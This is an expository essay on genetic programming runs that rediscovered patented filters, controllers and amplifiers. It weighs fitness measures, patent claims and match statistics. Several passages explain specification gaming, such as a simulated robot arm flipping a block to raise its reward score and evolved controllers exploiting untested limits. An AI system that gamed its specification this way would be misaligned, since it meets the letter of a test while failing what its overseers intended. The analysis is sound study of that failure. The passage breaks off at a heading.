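# Automated rediscovery of patented designs: what it shows about search-based optimizers and specifications

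## Genetic programming, patents and the question they raise

Genetic programming is an automatic search method in which a computer keeps a population of programs, runs and scores each one, and breeds new programs from the better scorers by recombining and altering their parts. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a "genetical or evolutionary search" with survival value as its criterion. Turing did not envision a population or anything like sexual recombination. John Holland added both in 1975 with the genetic algorithm, which breeds strings of characters. Over the next two decades, several researchers, notably John Koza of Stanford University, extended the method from strings to working programs.

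Starting in 1996, Koza and his colleagues applied genetic programming to electrical circuits, and later to controllers and lens systems. They took many of their targets from the patent record, and some of the resulting designs, including a filter and a controller, matched inventions that engineers had patented decades before. In the same years, evolutionary search also regularly produced programs that scored very well on a test without doing what the test was meant to check for. Researchers now keep catalogs of these cases.

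Both kinds of result come from the same setup: an optimizer, a written test, and a person whose intent the test is supposed to capture. The question is when such a search finds the design a human found, when it finds a different design that works, and when it exploits a gap in the test.

### The loop, with a small example

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, lists five things the user must supply before a run starts: the terminals (inputs and constants), the functions that combine them, the fitness measure (the number the search optimizes), settings such as the population size, and a rule for stopping. The terminals and functions determine the space in which the search can move. The fitness measure is the main way the user specifies the goal of the search.

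Genetic programming represents programs as trees, with functions at the branching points and terminals at the leaves. Koza and Poli's worked example searches for a program that computes x² + x + 1 for values of x between −1 and +1. The terminals are x and numerical constants, and the functions are the four arithmetic operations, with division returning 1 when the divisor is zero so that no program can crash. Fitness is the area between the candidate's curve and the target curve, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The example uses a population of four, while real populations run to thousands or millions.

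The computer begins by assembling four programs at random. They are equivalent to x + 1, with an error of 0.67; x² + 1, with an error of 1.0; the constant 2, with an error of about 1.7; and x, with an error of 2.67. None is accurate, but selection only requires that some have lower errors than others. The computer deliberately picks parents at random, with odds that favor low error, so the best program can be passed over and the worst can be chosen.

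Three operations then produce the next generation. Reproduction copies x + 1 unchanged. Mutation replaces the constant 2 with a randomly grown fragment, in this case x ÷ x. This equals 1 everywhere, even at zero, because division by zero is defined here to return 1, and the error falls to 1.0. Crossover picks a random point in each of two parent trees and swaps the subtrees at those points. Here the parents are (x + 1) − 0 and x·x + 1. The fragment x + 1 from the first parent replaces the first x in the second, producing (x + 1)·x + 1, which expands to x² + x + 1. Its error is zero, below the user's limit of 0.01, so the run stops. The other child of the crossover is x again.

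Koza and Poli acknowledge that the example is contrived; real runs go on for many generations. In practice, crossover produces about 90 percent of each new generation, copying about 8 percent, and mutation about 1 percent. The last percent or so comes from operations that add or remove subroutines.

Even so, the toy run already contains both difficulties that come up with patented circuits. First, the answer is correct but has a form that few people would write down, so whether the search "found" the target polynomial depends on whether one compares what the two expressions compute or how they are built. Second, the test covers only the range from −1 to +1. Since the area is usually too awkward to compute exactly, the computer checks some dozens or hundreds of points in that range. Infinitely many curves pass through those points but differ from the target between or beyond them, and all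 of them would get a perfect score. This matters little for a polynomial, but an engineer who tests a circuit at only one temperature has the same problem.

### From a program tree to a circuit

A circuit has loops and cross-connections, so a tree can't serve directly as its wiring diagram. Koza's group therefore used developmental genetic programming, in which each program in the population is a tree of instructions for building a circuit. Execution starts from an embryo, a minimal circuit that is often a single modifiable wire, and each instruction changes it slightly.

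The embryo sits inside a test fixture, the fixed circuitry in which the computer measures every candidate. The online tutorial *Developmental Genetic Programming* shows a fixture with a signal source, a source resistor, a load resistor and a point where the output voltage appears. Its embryo is two modifiable wires, and the output is always zero before development begins. The first instruction replaces one wire with a capacitor, and a small arithmetic subtree attached to the instruction sets its value. Other instructions divide a part into two in series or in parallel, connect distant points of the circuit, or end development at a given point. When the instructions run out, the circuit in the fixture is the candidate. Crossover still works on the trees, so it moves a whole building sequence from one circuit's tree into another's.

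By Koza's account, this stage uses less engineering knowledge than one might expect. The functions insert ordinary components and join them in ordinary ways to produce a netlist, the table of parts and connections that circuit engineers already feed to their simulators. The netlist contains no filter theory or rules of thumb. This matters because a rediscovery means little if the building blocks already contain the invention. The choice of blocks still constrains the outcome, since a run that can place only capacitors and inductors will never produce a transistor amplifier.

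The netlist then goes to SPICE, a family of circuit simulators that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1970s. SPICE solves the equations for the voltage at each junction and the currents through the components, in a steady state, across a range of signal frequencies, or over time. The fitness measure turns the resulting numbers into a score. For a filter, it could add up the gaps between the simulated output and the wanted output at a list of frequencies, with a heavier penalty for gaps beyond some tolerance. The score holds only for the temperature, supply voltage and component models that the experimenter supplied. Testing at a second temperature requires a second simulation of every candidate in every generation, and simulation already takes up most of the computing time in most of the work that Koza surveys. Experimenters may therefore keep tests narrow to save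 computing time, as well as through oversight.

Engineers distinguish a circuit's topology, which is what components it has and how they connect, from its sizing, which is the components' numerical values. Circuits with the same topology can behave differently if their sizing differs. For example, suppose two resistors are connected in series across a battery and the output is measured across the second. If the resistors are equal, the output is half the battery voltage. If the first has nine times the resistance of the second, the output is a tenth of the battery voltage. Searching for topology and sizing together is much harder than tuning the values in a circuit someone else has designed.

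Topology and sizing do not fully specify a physical circuit. As the US patent *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis, placement and routing of complex structures* explains, two circuits can have the same topology and sizing but differ in layout, the placement of parts and wires. Layout affects the circuit's area and how long signals take to travel along its wires. It also causes parasitic effects, small unplanned electrical interactions that designers of simple circuits can sometimes ignore.

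### What a patent certifies

These researchers liked patents as a yardstick because someone else had already judged the inventions. The Turing test checks whether a machine's performance can pass for a human's. Streeter, Keane and Koza (2002), in *Routine Duplication of Post-2000 Patented Inventions by Means of Genetic Programming*, suggest that a machine that duplicates a patented invention passes a version of this test with the Patent Office as judge. Koza and Poli argue for outside judges in general. They say a result should not count as competitive with human work merely because specialists in machine intelligence endorse it, and patents come first in their list of eight qualifying criteria.

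That is a reasonable argument for the yardstick, but its strength depends on what the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) judged. US law allows a patent on a "new and useful" machine, process or material, provided the invention would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. The usefulness requirement is easy to meet. The USPTO's *2107 Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement*, part of its manual for examiners, rely on court rulings that "a small degree of utility is sufficient". An invention may perform crudely and need not work under all conditions. It fails the requirement only if it is totally incapable of a useful result, as a perpetual motion machine is.

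The patent process does not assess whether an invention is the best way to do the job. The closest requirement in the statute is that inventors disclose the "best mode", meaning the best version they know of. As Koza rightly concludes, a patent records one solution to a problem, there are usually others, and the patented one may not be optimal. We therefore can't tell whether a search has found the optimum just by checking whether its result matches the patented design.

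The legal reach of a patent depends on its claims, the numbered sentences at its end. Their main purpose, according to the USPTO's *2173 Claims Must Particularly Point Out and Distinctly Claim the Invention*, is to let the public know where infringement begins. A device literally infringes a claim when it contains every element of that claim, as the law article *The Test for Patent Infringement Under the Doctrine of Equivalents* explains.

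Suppose a claim describes an amplifier with a transistor, a resistor that feeds part of the output back to the input, and a capacitor across that resistor. Under the usual form of claim, any circuit with all three parts connected that way infringes, whatever else it contains. The resistor's value doesn't matter either, unless the claim specifies one. A circuit that achieves the same amplification without the capacitor does not literally infringe. If only literal infringement counted, anyone could easily avoid a patent by swapping one part for a very similar one, so courts also apply the doctrine of equivalents. The test, as given in the USPTO's *2186 Relationship to the Doctrine of Equivalents*, is whether the substitute matches the claimed element in its function, the way it works and its result.

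Infringement does not require copying, so the concept makes sense for a search that has never had access to the patent. But many of the patents in question expired long ago, so nobody could infringe them in a legal sense, and the researchers who evolved a circuit, rather than a court, judge whether it "infringes". An infringing match is therefore an evolved design that the researchers judge to fall within the patent's claims, while a functional duplicate does the patented invention's job but falls outside them. Claims on circuits mostly list parts and connections, so a match is mainly one of topology.

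### Specifications, goals and the gap between them

In work on automated search, a specification is everything the experimenter writes down for the optimizer: the fitness measure, the test conditions, the permitted components and the limits on them. Patent lawyers use the same word for the written description in a patent. The intended goal is what the experimenter wants from the design, including requirements nobody wrote down, such as that an amplifier should work in cold weather.

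*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a survey by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the standard definition of specification gaming: a behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of its examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

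Whether this is a failure depends on what someone wanted. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the flip is a success for a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can maximize a given reward. Similarly, a circuit that works only at 27 degrees Celsius games a telephone manufacturer's goal but suits a physicist whose laboratory stays at that temperature. So nobody can identify gaming from the netlist alone.

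Surprise doesn't distinguish the two kinds of solution either. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, astonished experts with a pivotal move against the champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place that move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and the flipped block at the other, but concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

Koza observes that an evolved design often differs from the patented one because the fitness measure leaves out considerations, some of them unconscious, that the human inventor had. Krakovna and colleagues similarly trace many cases of specification gaming to details that never occurred to the designer. The omission is the same in both cases, but its effect depends on what is missing. Leaving out an inventor's habit or preference allows the search to find something new, while leaving out a real requirement allows the search to violate it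 without penalty.

Whether a high-scoring design resembles the human design is therefore a separate question from whether it meets the intended goal.

| | Meets the intended goal | Fails the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Resembles the human design** | Convergence: the patented topology, with values that work | Gaming behind a familiar structure: the patented topology, with values that pass the test and fail outside it |
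| **Differs from the human design** | Novel valid design: another way to do the job | Gaming in its usual form: an unfamiliar design that exploits a gap in the test |

People usually ask whether the optimizer converges on what humans found or cheats, which covers only two of these cells. The optimizer can also produce a novel valid design, and Koza's argument that most engineering problems have many solutions gives some reason to expect a good number of them. A design can also fall in the upper right cell, because a patent can cover a device that works crudely and only under some conditions, and a sound topology with badly chosen values may not work at all outside the test.

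The boundary between the rows is less clear than it looks in the table. Koza distinguishes three outcomes. An evolved design may infringe the patent, use the same scientific principle with a structure that falls outside the claims, or bear no resemblance to the patented solution. The second outcome is a match when comparing principles but not when comparing claims, so any count of rediscoveries depends on which comparison is used.

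Somebody therefore has to compare a circuit with the patent claims to find its row, and test it under conditions that the specification left out to find its column. The tests should preferably cover the circuit's whole operating envelope, which is the range of temperature, supply voltage, load and manufacturing variation in which it must work. The fitness score cannot determine the row or the column, because every design in the table has a good score.

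## How a search run reached a patented filter, controller and amplifier

Between 1996 and 2003, Koza's group reported runs that arrived at a filter patented in 1917, a controller patented in 1942 and an amplifier principle patented in 1937. The experimenters did not describe the patented designs to the search in any of these runs, but they decided what to measure, which components to allow and where to set the limits. Some features of the results follow directly from those decisions.

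### Campbell's filter

A lowpass filter passes slow oscillations and blocks fast ones. George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph patented a ladder-shaped version in 1917. Some eighty years later, Koza, Bennett and colleagues, in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, described runs that had to design such a filter from scratch, using only inductors and capacitors. The filter had to pass all frequencies below 1,000 Hz and suppress all those above 2,000 Hz. An inductor is a coil that impedes a current more the faster the current oscillates. A capacitor does the opposite, blocking steady currents and letting fast ones through.

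The embryo had two modifiable wires, and each candidate program had one branch of instructions per wire. Component values could range over ten orders of magnitude.

The population was 640,000 programs, with 10,000 on each of 64 processors. In every generation, each processor sent 2 percent of its programs, chosen by fitness, to each of its four neighbors. This let good designs spread while the 64 groups still developed partly independently.

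SPICE computed each candidate's output voltage at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100,000 Hz, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The source supplied 2 volts. An ideal filter would deliver exactly 1 volt throughout the passband, the range it should pass, and 0 volts throughout the stopband, the range it should suppress. The fitness measure was a weighted sum of the errors, so lower was better:

F = W₁d₁ + W₂d₂ + … + W₁₀₁d₁₀₁

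Each d is the gap in volts between the actual and ideal outputs at one frequency. Each W is a weight that is ten times larger when the gap exceeds the tolerance.

| Frequencies | Points | Ideal output | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 Hz | 61 | 1 V | 0.970 to 1 V | below 0.970 V |
| between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz | 5 | none | errors count as zero | errors count as zero |
| 2,000 to 100,000 Hz | 35 | 0 V | up to 0.001 V | above 0.001 V |

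An imaginary circuit that is almost good enough might deliver 0.99 volts at 60 of the passband points but only 0.95 volts at the last one, 1,000 Hz. In the stopband, it might let through 0.0005 volts at 34 points and 0.004 volts at the point nearest 2,000 Hz. The 60 small passband errors add 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 to the score, and the large one adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The 34 small stopband errors add 34 × 0.0005 = 0.017, and the large one adds 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, for a total of 1.157.

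This circuit fails the specification at two frequencies. A second circuit meets it everywhere, delivering 0.975 volts at every passband point and staying within tolerance in the stopband. But the second circuit gets the worse score, because its passband errors alone add up to 61 × 0.025 = 1.525. The measure also gives stopband errors little weight because it counts them in absolute volts. Leaking four times the permitted voltage added only 0.04 to the first circuit's score. So even this carefully built measure can rank a circuit that fails the specification above one that meets it. Koza and colleagues separately counted "hits", the frequencies at which a circuit's output was acceptable or did not matter. The first circuit would have 99 hits and the second all 101.

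SPICE could not simulate most of the random circuits in generation 0, the initial population, so they got a penalty score of 100 million. Koza reports that the best circuit in that generation had a single capacitor connecting the signal path to ground.

A single capacitor makes a poor filter, but it scores far better than no filter. A plain connection from source to load delivers 1 volt at every frequency, which is perfect in the passband but incurs a penalty of 35 × 10 = 350 in the stopband. Adding a capacitor, sized so that the output drops to 71 percent at 1,000 Hz, reduces the score to about 60. The output at 2,000 Hz is still around 0.45 volts, where the specification allows 0.001, but the improvement is enough for the circuit to be selected.

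Early winners have so few working parts because, as Koza explains, a random process almost never gets several parts right at once. Suppose a random circuit has two capacitors and two inductors that all affect the output. For the circuit to act as a lowpass filter, both capacitors would probably have to run from the signal path to ground, and both inductors would have to lie along the path. All four values would also have to suit each other. A single capacitor to ground, however, helps on its own, and later generations can extend it.

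In generation 32, after about 21 million candidates, the run produced a circuit with a score of 0.00781 and all 101 hits. It was a ladder of seven rungs, each with an inductor along the signal path and a capacitor to ground. The inductors hold back fast oscillations, and the capacitors drain off some of what gets past. The group checked the circuit's performance in a second, commercial simulator. In Koza's judgment, the circuit infringes Campbell's patent.

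The group gave the search no filter theory, but they matched the tolerances to a known design, a fifth-order elliptic filter. They therefore knew in advance that a circuit of inductors and capacitors could meet them. By the standard filter formulas, a plain ladder needs at least seven components to do so.

The physics of the components then determines much of the arrangement, as a companion experiment confirms. The group kept the same embryo and permitted components and changed only the fitness measure, swapping the passband and the stopband to specify a highpass filter. In generation 27 of one run, the search produced a ladder with capacitors along the signal path and inductors to ground, the reverse of the lowpass arrangement. The difference must come from the change in the fitness measure.

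Many lowpass runs ended in topologies that human engineers use, but not always in a ladder. One run produced a "bridged T", in which a component bridges a T-shaped group of others. Another, in which programs could reuse subroutines, found the elliptic filter that Wilhelm Cauer patented in the 1930s, a significant advance on the plain ladder. A fifth-order elliptic filter needs only seven components, while a ladder with seven two-part rungs has fourteen, so an engineer who had to pay for the parts would prefer Cauer's design. The fitness measure was based only on voltages, so a ladder that met the specification could win with twice as many components as necessary. The match with Campbell's patent thus depends partly on chance in a particular run and partly on the experimenters' having left cost out of the score.

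### Jones's controller

A controller makes another system behave as instructed. Cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's engine until its speed matches the speed the driver has set. Engineers call the system under control the plant, the desired value the reference signal, and the controller's output the control variable.

In 1999 Koza's group tried genetic programming on a problem from a well-known control textbook, by Dorf and Bishop. Soltoggio (2004), in *A Comparison of Genetic Programming and Genetic Algorithms*, later rebuilt the evolved controller and tested it in his own simulations. The plant has two lags, meaning that its output follows its input with two successive delays, roughly as a boiler first warms a radiator and the radiator then warms the room. If u is the control variable and y the plant's output, the plant obeys

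τ²y″ + 2τy′ + y = Ku

Here y′ is the rate at which the output changes, and y″, the second derivative, is the rate at which y′ changes. K is the plant's gain, the ratio of output to input once the output has settled, and τ is the length of each lag. A single controller must work for every K between 1 and 2 and every τ between 0.5 and 1.

The textbook solves this with a PID controller and a filter on the reference signal. A PID controller adds three terms: one proportional to the current error, one to the error accumulated so far (the integral), and one to the error's rate of change (the derivative). Albert Callender and Allan Stevenson patented such a controller in 1939. In 1942, Harry Jones of the Brown Instrument Company patented a version with a fourth term, for the second derivative.

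Koza's group gave the search the signal-processing blocks that control engineers ordinarily use, including amplifiers, adders, subtractors, integrators, differentiators, and blocks that delay or anticipate a signal. The inputs were the reference signal and the plant's output. *Method and apparatus for automatic synthesis of controllers* (Bennett, Keane and colleagues, 2006), the group's patent on the method, explains that the search determines the number of blocks and their types, connections and values. The group also limited the control variable to between -40 and +40 volts.

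The main measure of performance was the integral of time-weighted absolute error, or ITAE. In each test, the reference signal jumps from 0 to 1 volt, and the computer multiplies the remaining error at each moment by the time since the jump:

ITAE = ∫ t · |reference − y| dt

Weighting the error by elapsed time gives little weight to a large error at the start, when no controller could avoid one, and more weight to errors that persist. A constant error of 0.1 volts adds 0.05 to the total during the first second but 0.95 during the tenth. According to Soltoggio, the full fitness measure combined several such indices and constraints.

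The best controller in generation 0 delayed the reference signal slightly, subtracted the plant's output and multiplied the difference by a constant. Koza says it did not come close to meeting the requirements, but it did act on the difference between the desired and actual output, which any feedback controller has to do.

That wasn't enough because this controller produces no output without an error, so some error always remains. Suppose the constant is 9 and K is 1. The plant then settles where y = 9 × (1 − y), which gives y = 0.9. If K is 2, it settles at about 0.95. The size of the error depends on K, which is uncertain. An integrator solves the problem by accumulating the error until none is left. The time-weighted measure and the uncertain K therefore come close to requiring an integral term, whether a person or a program designs the controller.

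The textbook design does not use a second derivative. The final evolved controller used one alongside the three standard terms and a filter on the reference signal, so Koza judges that the controller infringes Jones's patent.

Koza, Keane and colleagues (1999) compared the evolved controller with the textbook's in *Automatic creation of both the topology and parameters for a robust controller*. The evolved controller was more than twice as good as measured by the integral of time-weighted absolute error (ITAE). It responded to a change in the reference signal in two-thirds of the time and was ten times better at suppressing disturbances at the plant's input.

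Soltoggio's simulations produced similar ratios, but he concluded the comparison was unfair. To show this, he also retuned the textbook's PID controller to act more forcefully. He doubled one tuning parameter, limited the integral term and tripled the feedback signal. The results for K = 1 and τ = 0.5 were as follows.

| | Textbook PID | Evolved controller | Retuned PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAE (mV·s²) | 49.0 | 19.8 | 13.5 |
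| Rise time (ms) | 391 | 239 | 210 |
| Settling time (ms) | 629 | 417 | 326 |
| Deviation after a disturbance (mV) | 6.0 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Overshoot (limit: 2%) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Highest control variable (V) | 8.6 | 19.4 | 36.0 |
| Fastest change in control variable (V/s) | 460 | 1,927 | 8,761 |

The retuned PID controller beats the evolved one on every measure the designer wants to minimize, and it has no second derivative. Most of the evolved controller's advantage over the textbook controller thus seems to come from how hard it drives the plant. The textbook controller was tuned to keep the control variable below its limit. With the slowest and weakest plant (K = 1 and τ = 1), the evolved and retuned controllers both reached the 40-volt limit. Soltoggio considers such heavy use of the actuator, the device that acts on the plant, unsuitable for most industrial applications.

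The evolved controller complied with its specification, which permitted 40 volts and set no limit on how fast the control variable could change. Soltoggio attributes the controller's better performance to these unstated constraints, which an experienced control engineer would have spotted but which the search "greedily explored".

The second derivative is part of the same problem. When a disturbance suddenly adds to the plant's input, the plant's equation implies that y″ jumps at once, while y and y′ change only gradually. A controller that measures y″ perfectly can therefore counter the disturbance before the output visibly changes. Real measurements contain noise, though, and differentiating twice greatly amplifies fast noise. The group's runs used noise-free signals, so using the second derivative carried no penalty. Soltoggio notes that an ideal second derivative gives the feedback path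 infinite bandwidth, which no physical device has, and he had to add a filter before he could simulate the controller realistically.

The second derivative, which brings this controller within Jones's patent, also benefited most from an unrealistic test. I would not call the match spurious, to the extent that Jones's own device worked with real signals, and the filtered version still did much better than the textbook design. But the specification did not require a second derivative, and it left out the main reason for avoiding one.

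Soltoggio then ran his own search. He fixed the structure as a PID controller with filters and used a genetic algorithm to set its eleven parameters. This time he capped the rate of change of the control variable at 10,000 volts per second. The resulting controller also operated at the limits, using "bang-bang" control, which swings between the upper and lower voltage limits as fast as the rate cap allows. For K = 2 and τ = 0.5, its ITAE was 2.8, compared with 19.9 for the evolved controller of Koza's group. An optimizer can evidently exploit a loose limit whether or not it also designs the structure.

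In the noise-free version of this run, the search effectively disabled the filters by moving them to very high frequencies. When Soltoggio made one change to the test conditions, adding noise to the feedback signal, the search brought the filters back into use and lowered the feedback gain.

The run by Koza's group took 44.5 hours on 66 processors, while tuning the textbook's PID controller takes a few calculations by hand. However, the group's method doesn't require the user to know control theory, although Soltoggio argues that this lack of knowledge leads to inapplicable controllers.

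### Black's amplifier

The third case comes from long-distance telephony, where the signal fades along the line and amplifiers have to restore it at intervals. Each amplifier also distorts the signal slightly, and the next one amplifies the distortion along with the speech. Guarnieri (2017), in *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More*, recounts that Western Electric hired Harold Black in 1921 and put him to work on a new three-channel telephone system. Its amplifiers produced too much distortion when connected one after another.

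Black first tried what engineers now call feedforward, which isolates the distortion by comparing the output with the input and then subtracts it. He applied for a patent on this in 1925 and built an experimental amplifier, but the method depends on precise balances between signals, which proved hard to achieve and maintain. He had the better idea in August 1927, on the Lackawanna Ferry on his way to work, according to the history column *Harold S. Black and the Negative Feedback Amplifier* (1997).

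Black's idea was to feed part of the output back to the input in reverse phase, so that it opposes the incoming signal. The lecture slides *The Benefits of Negative Feedback* quote him as saying that this gave him "a means of canceling out the distortion in the output". To do this, he had to build an amplifier with much more gain than he needed and then give up the excess.

The mathematics is short. Let x be the input, y the output, A the amplifier's own gain, and d the distortion that it adds. If a fraction β of the output is subtracted from the input, then

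y = A(x − βy) + d

and solving for y gives

y = Ax / (1 + Aβ) + d / (1 + Aβ)

Feedback divides both the gain and the distortion by 1 + Aβ. For example, an amplifier with a gain A of 10,000 and a feedback fraction β of 0.01 has a gain of about 99 with feedback. Distortion that was 5 percent of the output falls to about 0.05 percent at the same output level. The gain also becomes much steadier. If A drops by half as the amplifier ages, the overall gain falls by only about 1 percent.

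Other engineers were slow to accept negative feedback. Edwin Armstrong's positive feedback, which returns the output in phase to increase amplification, dominated their thinking. Black applied for his patent in August 1928 and waited more than nine years for it. He later recalled that this was partly because the concept "was so contrary to established beliefs". He said the British Patent Office treated the application like one for a perpetual motion machine, and continued to do so even though 70 of the amplifiers were working in a telephone building in Morristown.

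In the book chapter *Reinvention of Negative Feedback* (2005), Koza's group describes applying genetic programming to Black's problem of reducing distortion. The search arrived at negative feedback. The group writes that Black's solution "flows almost effortlessly" from a run once someone has stated his problem at a high level. They attribute the idea's slow acceptance to people's tendency to think along well-worn paths, and argue that a search has no established beliefs to overcome.

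The history supports only part of this. The nine-year wait came after Black had found the solution, so it shows how hard the idea was for others to accept. The six years between Black's hiring and the ferry ride, including the detour through feedforward, are better evidence of how hard the idea was to find. A computer search might well have shortened those years, but only if someone had given it a suitable measure of success.

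Writing that measure involves a good part of the invention, because Black's insight was largely that it was worth giving up gain to reduce distortion. By the formula, negative feedback lowers gain and distortion by the same factor. A measure that rewards every increase in gain can therefore penalize a feedback connection more than it rewards the lower distortion. An engineer used to Armstrong's circuits, where the whole point of feedback was to increase gain, could easily have written such a measure. Negative feedback scores best when the measure rewards a fixed, moderate gain with as little distortion as possible, and the amplifier has gain to spare.

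Once the measure allows that trade, it is quite plausible that a run could find feedback "almost effortlessly". In an amplifier that already inverts its signal, a single resistor from output to input can provide it. Even a little feedback reduces distortion, and more reduces it further, so each increase can improve the score. Similarly, the lone capacitor in the filter run helped before any other part was in place.

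The task is much harder if the search has to build the amplifier too. In the same experiments as the filter, Koza and colleagues evolved an amplifier with a gain of 1,000 from transistors, resistors and capacitors, starting from an embryo with some additional fixed components. The fitness measure penalized the wrong gain, an off-center output and two kinds of nonlinearity, which causes distortion. The best circuit had a distortion of just 0.17 percent. Finding it took little human effort only because the computer worked through 109 generations of 640,000 candidates, or some 70 million circuits.

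A design can also meet a request for low distortion without negative feedback. Black's earlier feedforward scheme would do very well in a simulator, where component values stay fixed and the balances never drift. He gave it up because real components drift, but a search would reject it for drift only if the test varied the components. Feedforward needs more parts, which makes it harder for a search to find, so negative feedback may still be the more likely result.

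Black recognized that his idea would work only if he could keep the amplifier from oscillating. Signals take time to pass through an amplifier, and at some high frequency the delay can turn opposing feedback into reinforcing feedback. If the gain around the loop is still large enough at that frequency, the amplifier oscillates, producing a tone of its own. The search calculated the transistor amplifier's fitness from its outputs at five steady input voltages, and such a test cannot reveal oscillation. The experimenters would have had to test for stability as well as distortion to find an amplifier that Black could have installed on a telephone line.

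## How often evolved designs matched the patent

In 2003, Koza's company, Genetic Programming Inc., published a list of 21 evolved designs that each do the job of one or more patented inventions. These inventions include Campbell's filter, Jones's controller and Black's amplifier, as well as filters by Otto Zobel and Wilhelm Cauer, a NAND gate (a basic element of digital logic) from Texas Instruments, an electronic thermometer, and a network that sorts seven items. The company judged that 11 of the designs infringe a patent and that the other 10 do the same job as a patented invention but fall outside the patent's claims.

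### Ten of fifteen, and two of twelve

Infringing matches were much more common among the older targets than the newer ones. The last six entries are analog circuits patented in 2000 and 2001, and Koza reports in his 2010 review that only one of the six evolved designs infringed. Ten of the 11 infringing matches must therefore come from the 15 older entries. Koza also looked at six lens systems that his group evolved after 2003, and only one infringed.

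| Targets | Designs | Infringing matches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions patented before 2000, on the 2003 list | 15 | 10 (by subtraction) | 67% |
| Circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Lens systems patented from 1940 to 2000 | 6 | 1 | 17% |

The subtraction works only if the 2003 list and the 2010 review classify the six newer circuits in the same way. They very probably do, because Koza and his colleagues made both sets of judgments and a 2004 article is consistent with both. In that article, *Routine automated synthesis of five patented analog circuits using genetic programming*, Koza, Keane and Streeter describe five of the six circuits as duplicating what the patents do. The sixth, which the group added in its 2003 book, is the one that infringes.

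Two matches in a sample of only 12 designs give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 48 percent for the underlying rate. Even so, if all 27 designs had been equally likely to infringe, a gap this large would occur only about once in 50 times, by Fisher's exact test. The test assumes that the entries are independent, which they aren't.

The way results got onto the list is a better explanation than the age of the inventions. Five of the six lens system patents date from between 1940 and 1985, which is evidence against the idea that old inventions are easier to rediscover.

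The group's 1999 book covers Campbell's ladder and some of Zobel's filter sections in the same chapter, and Cauer's elliptic filter came from the same lowpass problem once programs could reuse subroutines. So several entries come from one specification that the group ran many times. Each entry was included because somebody recognized a patented structure in the output, and a run that ended in an unpatented filter did not count as a miss. Jones's controller is similar, since the group took that problem from a textbook, not from his patent.

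For Sidney Darlington's 1953 patent, Koza's table lists the rediscovery of a "recognizable" gain stage and a Darlington section (a small group of transistors in which one drives the next) within an amplifier and other circuits. Matching one part of a larger circuit is much easier than matching a whole device.

Repeated runs alone could produce much of the gap. Koza, Jones and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, report only 11 full runs on the six newer circuits, or fewer than two per patent. If each run had a one-in-six chance of producing a design within the patent's claims, six runs on the same problem would have a chance of 1 − (5/6)⁶, or about 67 percent, of producing at least one match. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the same search could produce both rates in the table.

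Four of the older entries have no single patent to match because each covers a whole group of inventions: circuits that compute mathematical functions, electronic thermometers, voltage references and amplifiers. Inventors have patented at least two dozen temperature-sensing circuits and hundreds of amplifiers. If all four entries are functional duplicates, as seems likely, then ten of the other 11 older entries infringe. Nearly every older entry with a definite patent would then be on the list because it matched that patent.

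For the newer circuits, the group worked in the opposite order, first choosing a patent, then writing a specification from it, running the search and comparing the result with the claims. The rate of 2 in 12 is therefore a much better estimate of how often a search finds the patented design when given only the function. The earlier rate of 10 in 15 is mostly evidence that patented designs turn up among the results of many runs.

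### What evolved in place of the patented circuits

Koza and colleagues found their newer targets by browsing patents issued to companies and university research institutions since January 1, 2000. They wanted to know how much a run delivers relative to the human intelligence put into it, which they call the method's yield, and how much work it takes to move from one problem to the next. They therefore kept the setup uniform across problems. Development usually started from a single modifiable wire, and they used no subroutines, even for circuits with obvious repetition.

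The one infringing match was again a filter. Robert Irvine and Bernd Kolb of Infineon Technologies had patented a tunable lowpass filter, in which a control signal moves the boundary between the frequencies it passes and those it blocks. Koza judges that the evolved circuit falls within the patent's claims.

Sang Gug Lee's patent covers a low-voltage balun, a circuit that turns one signal into two of equal size, one the mirror image of the other. Radio designers use baluns to connect a single-ended circuit to one that works on the difference between two wires. The 2002 paper by Streeter, Keane and Koza describes the fitness measure, which checked the size and timing of both outputs across a range of frequencies and penalized distortion, with a supply of only 1 volt.

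Lee's main addition to the conventional circuit, and in his view the point of his invention, was a capacitor that blocks steady current from reaching one transistor's input but lets the signal through. The evolved circuit has a capacitor in the same role and scored about four times better than Lee's circuit on the group's measure. Yet Koza counts it among the five that do not infringe, so it must lack some other element of the claims.

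Stefano Cipriani and Anthony Takeshian of Conexant Systems patented a compact circuit whose output is the cube of its input, so an input of 0.5 should give 0.125. The group scored candidates by how far their output was from the correct cube for several changing input signals. The winning circuit hardly resembled the patented one and had about 60 percent of its average error. The patent's claims in effect describe one particular circuit in detail, so almost any other way of cubing a voltage would fall outside them.

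A patent from IBM is harder to classify. Timothy Daun-Lindberg and Michael Miller designed a device that tests power supplies by drawing a large, controllable current from them. Their circuit and the evolved one both divide the current among several parallel transistors, but have little else in common. Because engineers routinely share heavy currents this way, it is unclear whether the search reproduced the inventors' principle or just arrived at ordinary good practice.

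The score comparisons are less impressive than they look because the search optimized its circuits for the group's fitness measure, which the human inventors had never seen. The inventors may well have given up some accuracy for a smaller chip, lower power consumption or steadier behavior at high temperatures. Soltoggio's objection to the controller comparison, that a design tuned to a particular test should be expected to beat one that wasn't, applies here too. Still, the scores show that the evolved circuits performed the patented function at least as well as the inventors' circuits under the conditions tested.

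### Six eyepieces

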